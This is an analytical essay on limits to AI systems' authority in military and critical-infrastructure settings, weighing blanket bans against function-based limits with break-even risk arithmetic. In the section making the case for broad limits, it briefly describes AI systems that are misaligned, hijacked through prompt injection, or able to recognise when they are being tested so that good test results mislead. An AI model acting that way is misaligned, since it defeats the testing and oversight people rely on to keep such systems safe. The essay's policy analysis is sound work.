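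In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other they must be involved before any "major military operation". The first would cover an AI system that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, but the second probably would not. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

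Researchers in both countries have proposed more specific limits. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued in 2026 that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments would not use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Both proposals restrict attacks but leave automated defence largely unrestricted.

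American legislators have proposed broader measures. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability in military systems and to protect soldiers' skills. Congress has not passed either. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Her proposal would limit which systems companies may build, regardless of how much authority those systems had.

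### The argument against blanket limits

The argument that blanket limits raise risk has four premises:

1. The limit covers functions that protect people as well as functions that endanger them.
2. People perform the protective functions worse than AI systems would.
3. Fixed protection systems cannot perform them instead.
4. The harm from losing this protection is greater than the harm that the limit prevents.

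The argument depends on all four. Bessent made a related argument about computer security, saying that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But his argument is about how fast to develop AI, and a country could develop excellent defensive AI while still requiring a person to approve the AI's actions.

The first premise depends mostly on how a law defines AI. The definition in the EU AI Act excludes ordinary train protection, and the Act does not ban safety components anyway. A ban that used the broad American definition could cover both TCAS and ATP. A rule requiring human approval can also remove protection, even if it never mentions protective systems, because it disables every function that must act faster than a person can respond. The premise is therefore false for the main existing texts, but it could easily be true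 for a badly written one.

The evidence for the second premise comes largely from TCAS, Auto GCAS and other fixed protection systems, which are not AI. The best evidence about learned systems comes from roads, where Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Even on roads, the benefit varies with the task. Automatic braking, for example, has done much less to prevent crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than with other vehicles. For power grids and chemical plants, there is little public evidence that an AI system with authority would do better than trained operators, and the cybersecurity agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

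### What fixed systems can and cannot replace

TCAS, ATP and reactor shutdown systems work without AI, so a ban on AI in aircraft, trains and reactors would not have stopped these systems from saving lives. Fixed systems work well when a simple measurement, such as speed, distance or pressure, shows the danger, but much worse when they have to recognise what is in view. The European Commission writes that systems without AI cannot handle the many kinds of road users and practically infinite number of possible situations that self-driving cars face.

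On railways, ATP cannot detect the trespassers who make up most railway deaths in the EU. A camera with learned image recognition might, but the train would still need enough distance to stop. Braking at 0.7 m/s², a train needs about 88 m to stop from 40 km/h and about 1,410 m from 160 km/h. A ban on such detectors could therefore lead to more people being killed by trams and slow trains, but would make little difference on fast lines.

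Cyber defence is a stronger case because both sides may be automated. Suppose a hostile program doubles the number of computers it controls every 30 seconds. Starting from one computer in a company with 5,000, it would control them all after about six minutes. A person who needs ten minutes to investigate and approve a disconnection would be too late. Jiang likewise warned that automated exchanges could escalate too quickly for humans to intervene.

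A fixed rule could stop some of these attacks, for example by disconnecting any computer that suddenly contacts hundreds of others. An attacker could avoid the rule by spreading slowly, but that gives people more time to respond, so a learned system is less necessary than the doubling example suggests. It may still be needed in some cases, because a capable AI attacker might combine many ordinary-looking actions at high speed, and no simple rule would separate them from legitimate work.

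The third premise is thus most plausible for detection. Once a learned system has identified a pedestrian or an intruder, the response can still be simple and bounded, such as braking or disconnecting one computer. A law could let the system trigger such a response while denying it any broader authority. This would remove much of the safety argument against the law.

### The case for broad limits

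A broad limit on an AI system's authority protects against several dangers without anyone having to tell them apart. The system may be misaligned, pursuing results its developers did not intend, or an attacker may hijack it, or its operators may misuse it. A system that cannot open a dam's gates cannot flood a valley in any of these cases, provided it has no way around the restriction.

An exemption based on testing is harder to maintain. The cybersecurity agencies warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. They also warn that a model can become less accurate as the industrial process changes. A system may therefore pass its tests and become dangerous later. Some of the newest models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety.

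Exceptions also tend to widen. The EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but this does not apply in policing or border control if the requirement is disproportionate under national or EU law, although a false match can do serious harm there. Dependence can make an exception permanent. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. If a plant introduced AI as a temporary exception, after ten years its staff might be unable to work without it, which is close to the situation Hendrycks and his colleagues want to prevent.

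A broad limit can weaken too, especially if it blocks something obviously useful. Companies may relabel a product so that it falls outside the definition, or persuade legislators to delay the rule. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before most of them took effect. A narrower limit might last longer because fewer people would have a reason to fight it. The claim that exceptions widen is a reasonable worry about institutions, but there is little experience with either kind of limit, and nobody has measured how often exceptions widen with AI.

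### A break-even calculation

The fourth premise is a comparison, which an invented example can make clearer. Suppose a blanket limit costs 100 lives a year because it blocks useful protection. It also reduces the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill one million people. If it reduces that chance by Δp, it prevents an average of Δp × 1,000,000 deaths a year, so it saves more lives than it costs if

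Δp > 100 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

The threshold is proportional to the number of deaths the limit causes and inversely proportional to the number of people the disaster would kill. The values in this table are illustrative.

| Lives the limit costs each year | Disaster kills 100,000 | Disaster kills 1 million | Disaster kills 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
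| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The benefit of a limit depends on how much it reduces the chance of disaster. To lower the yearly chance by 1 in 10,000, a limit would have to remove a hundredth of the risk if that chance is 1 in 100, and all of it if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Many limits would leave some of the danger, because an agent without authority over a power grid might still break into its computers.

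A limit can also increase the chance of a disaster. Suppose it removes a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000 from misbehaving AI systems but adds 2 in 10,000 by slowing defences against cyberattack. The net reduction is 1 in 10,000, which is only enough to offset the deaths the limit causes in ordinary years. If the added risk were 4 in 10,000, the limit would cause those deaths and also make a disaster more likely.

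Nobody knows how many deaths result from a limit on AI authority. To find out, researchers would have to compare an AI system with the best fixed system and the best trained people doing the same job, and a ban prevents the most direct comparison. They could still run the AI system without authority and record what it would have done. This would show how often it detected real dangers and raised false alarms, but not how people would behave once they relied on it.

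The size of the reduction is even harder to know, because no AI system has caused a disaster on this scale. Under the statistical rule used for false missile launches, about 30,000 years without a disaster would be needed to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000. Estimates must therefore come from expert judgement, simulations and smaller incidents, which leave a lot of room for disagreement.

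However, a limit that probably does nothing can still have an expected benefit. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90% chance that a limit does nothing and a 10% chance that it reduces the yearly risk by 1 in 500. The average reduction is 1 in 5,000, which is twice the break-even figure. This is an argument for precaution, but it can justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough. The same reasoning applies to the chance that a limit weakens a country's defences, so it doesn't always favour the limit.

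### Authority only to enter a safe state

A government could instead set limits by function. One version would let an AI system put equipment into a safe state but not start a dangerous process or block a person from stopping one. In the break-even example, suppose the blanket limit reduces the yearly risk by 2 in 10,000. It then prevents an average of 200 deaths a year and causes 100, for a net saving of 100 lives. If a limit by function causes only 10 deaths a year, it has to keep 55% of the blanket limit's benefit to do equally well (0.55 × 200 − 10 = 100). It does better if its exceptions are narrow enough to restore less than 45% of the risk the blanket limit removes.

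A reactor shutdown fits this approach well. Engineers could connect an AI system so that it can release the control rods but not hold them up, and leave the existing protection system in place. A hijacked AI could then cause a needless shutdown but could not prevent a necessary one. Shutting down a 1,000 MW reactor unnecessarily for a day loses 24,000 MWh of electricity, which is expensive but usually safe.

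The arrangement still needs a limit on how many reactors the system can affect. If the same faulty software shut down 20 such reactors together, the grid would suddenly lose 20,000 MW, and the reactors would still need power for cooling. The benefit may be modest, since fixed equipment already shuts reactors down. Cooling a reactor after shutdown, which went wrong at Three Mile Island, is more complicated, and an AI system that managed it would need much broader authority.

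Disconnecting part of a power grid is less clearly safe. Cutting off some customers can save the rest of the grid when power is short, but it leaves people without light, heat or medical equipment. It can also make an emergency worse when the voltage is too high, as in the Iberian blackout. An AI system with this authority would need a fixed monitor that allowed a disconnection only when the grid was short of power and the voltage was not too high.

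People could also decide in advance which districts the system may disconnect, leaving hospitals off the list, and cap the total. The cap has to apply to all copies of the system together, because if 50 substations each had an AI system that could disconnect 100 MW, one shared error could disconnect 5,000 MW at once. Within such limits, authority to disconnect customers could be useful when action is needed within seconds and nobody has time to approve it. Beyond those limits, a stop rule would not help much, since stopping the AI does not reconnect a grid that has already collapsed.

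Releasing a weapon is the opposite of entering a safe state, so this kind of limit would give AI no authority to do it. Banning AI from launching nuclear weapons gives up little protection, because retaliation comes too late to stop an attack. The first premise of the argument against blanket limits therefore fails in this case. A country can also try to deter attacks without letting a machine launch its weapons.

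An AI system with authority only to block a launch would be safer, but not harmless. An enemy who hijacked it could disarm the country, and a government that feared this would probably refuse to install it. A soft override might be more acceptable. The system could flag an order that conflicted with other evidence and require a second confirmation, which the commanders could give if they still believed the attack was real. The extra minute would be a disadvantage if missiles were about to arrive.

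Shooting down an incoming missile is harder to classify, because firing protects the people on a ship but holding fire does not put them in a safe state. The missile may hit while the system waits for approval. A commander could switch on the automatic defence only when an attack is likely, restrict it to fast objects heading for the ship, and keep the power to switch it off. The system could still mistake an airliner for a missile, but this is much less likely on the open sea than near an airport. It could therefore reasonably have authority to fire at sea but need human approval near an airport.
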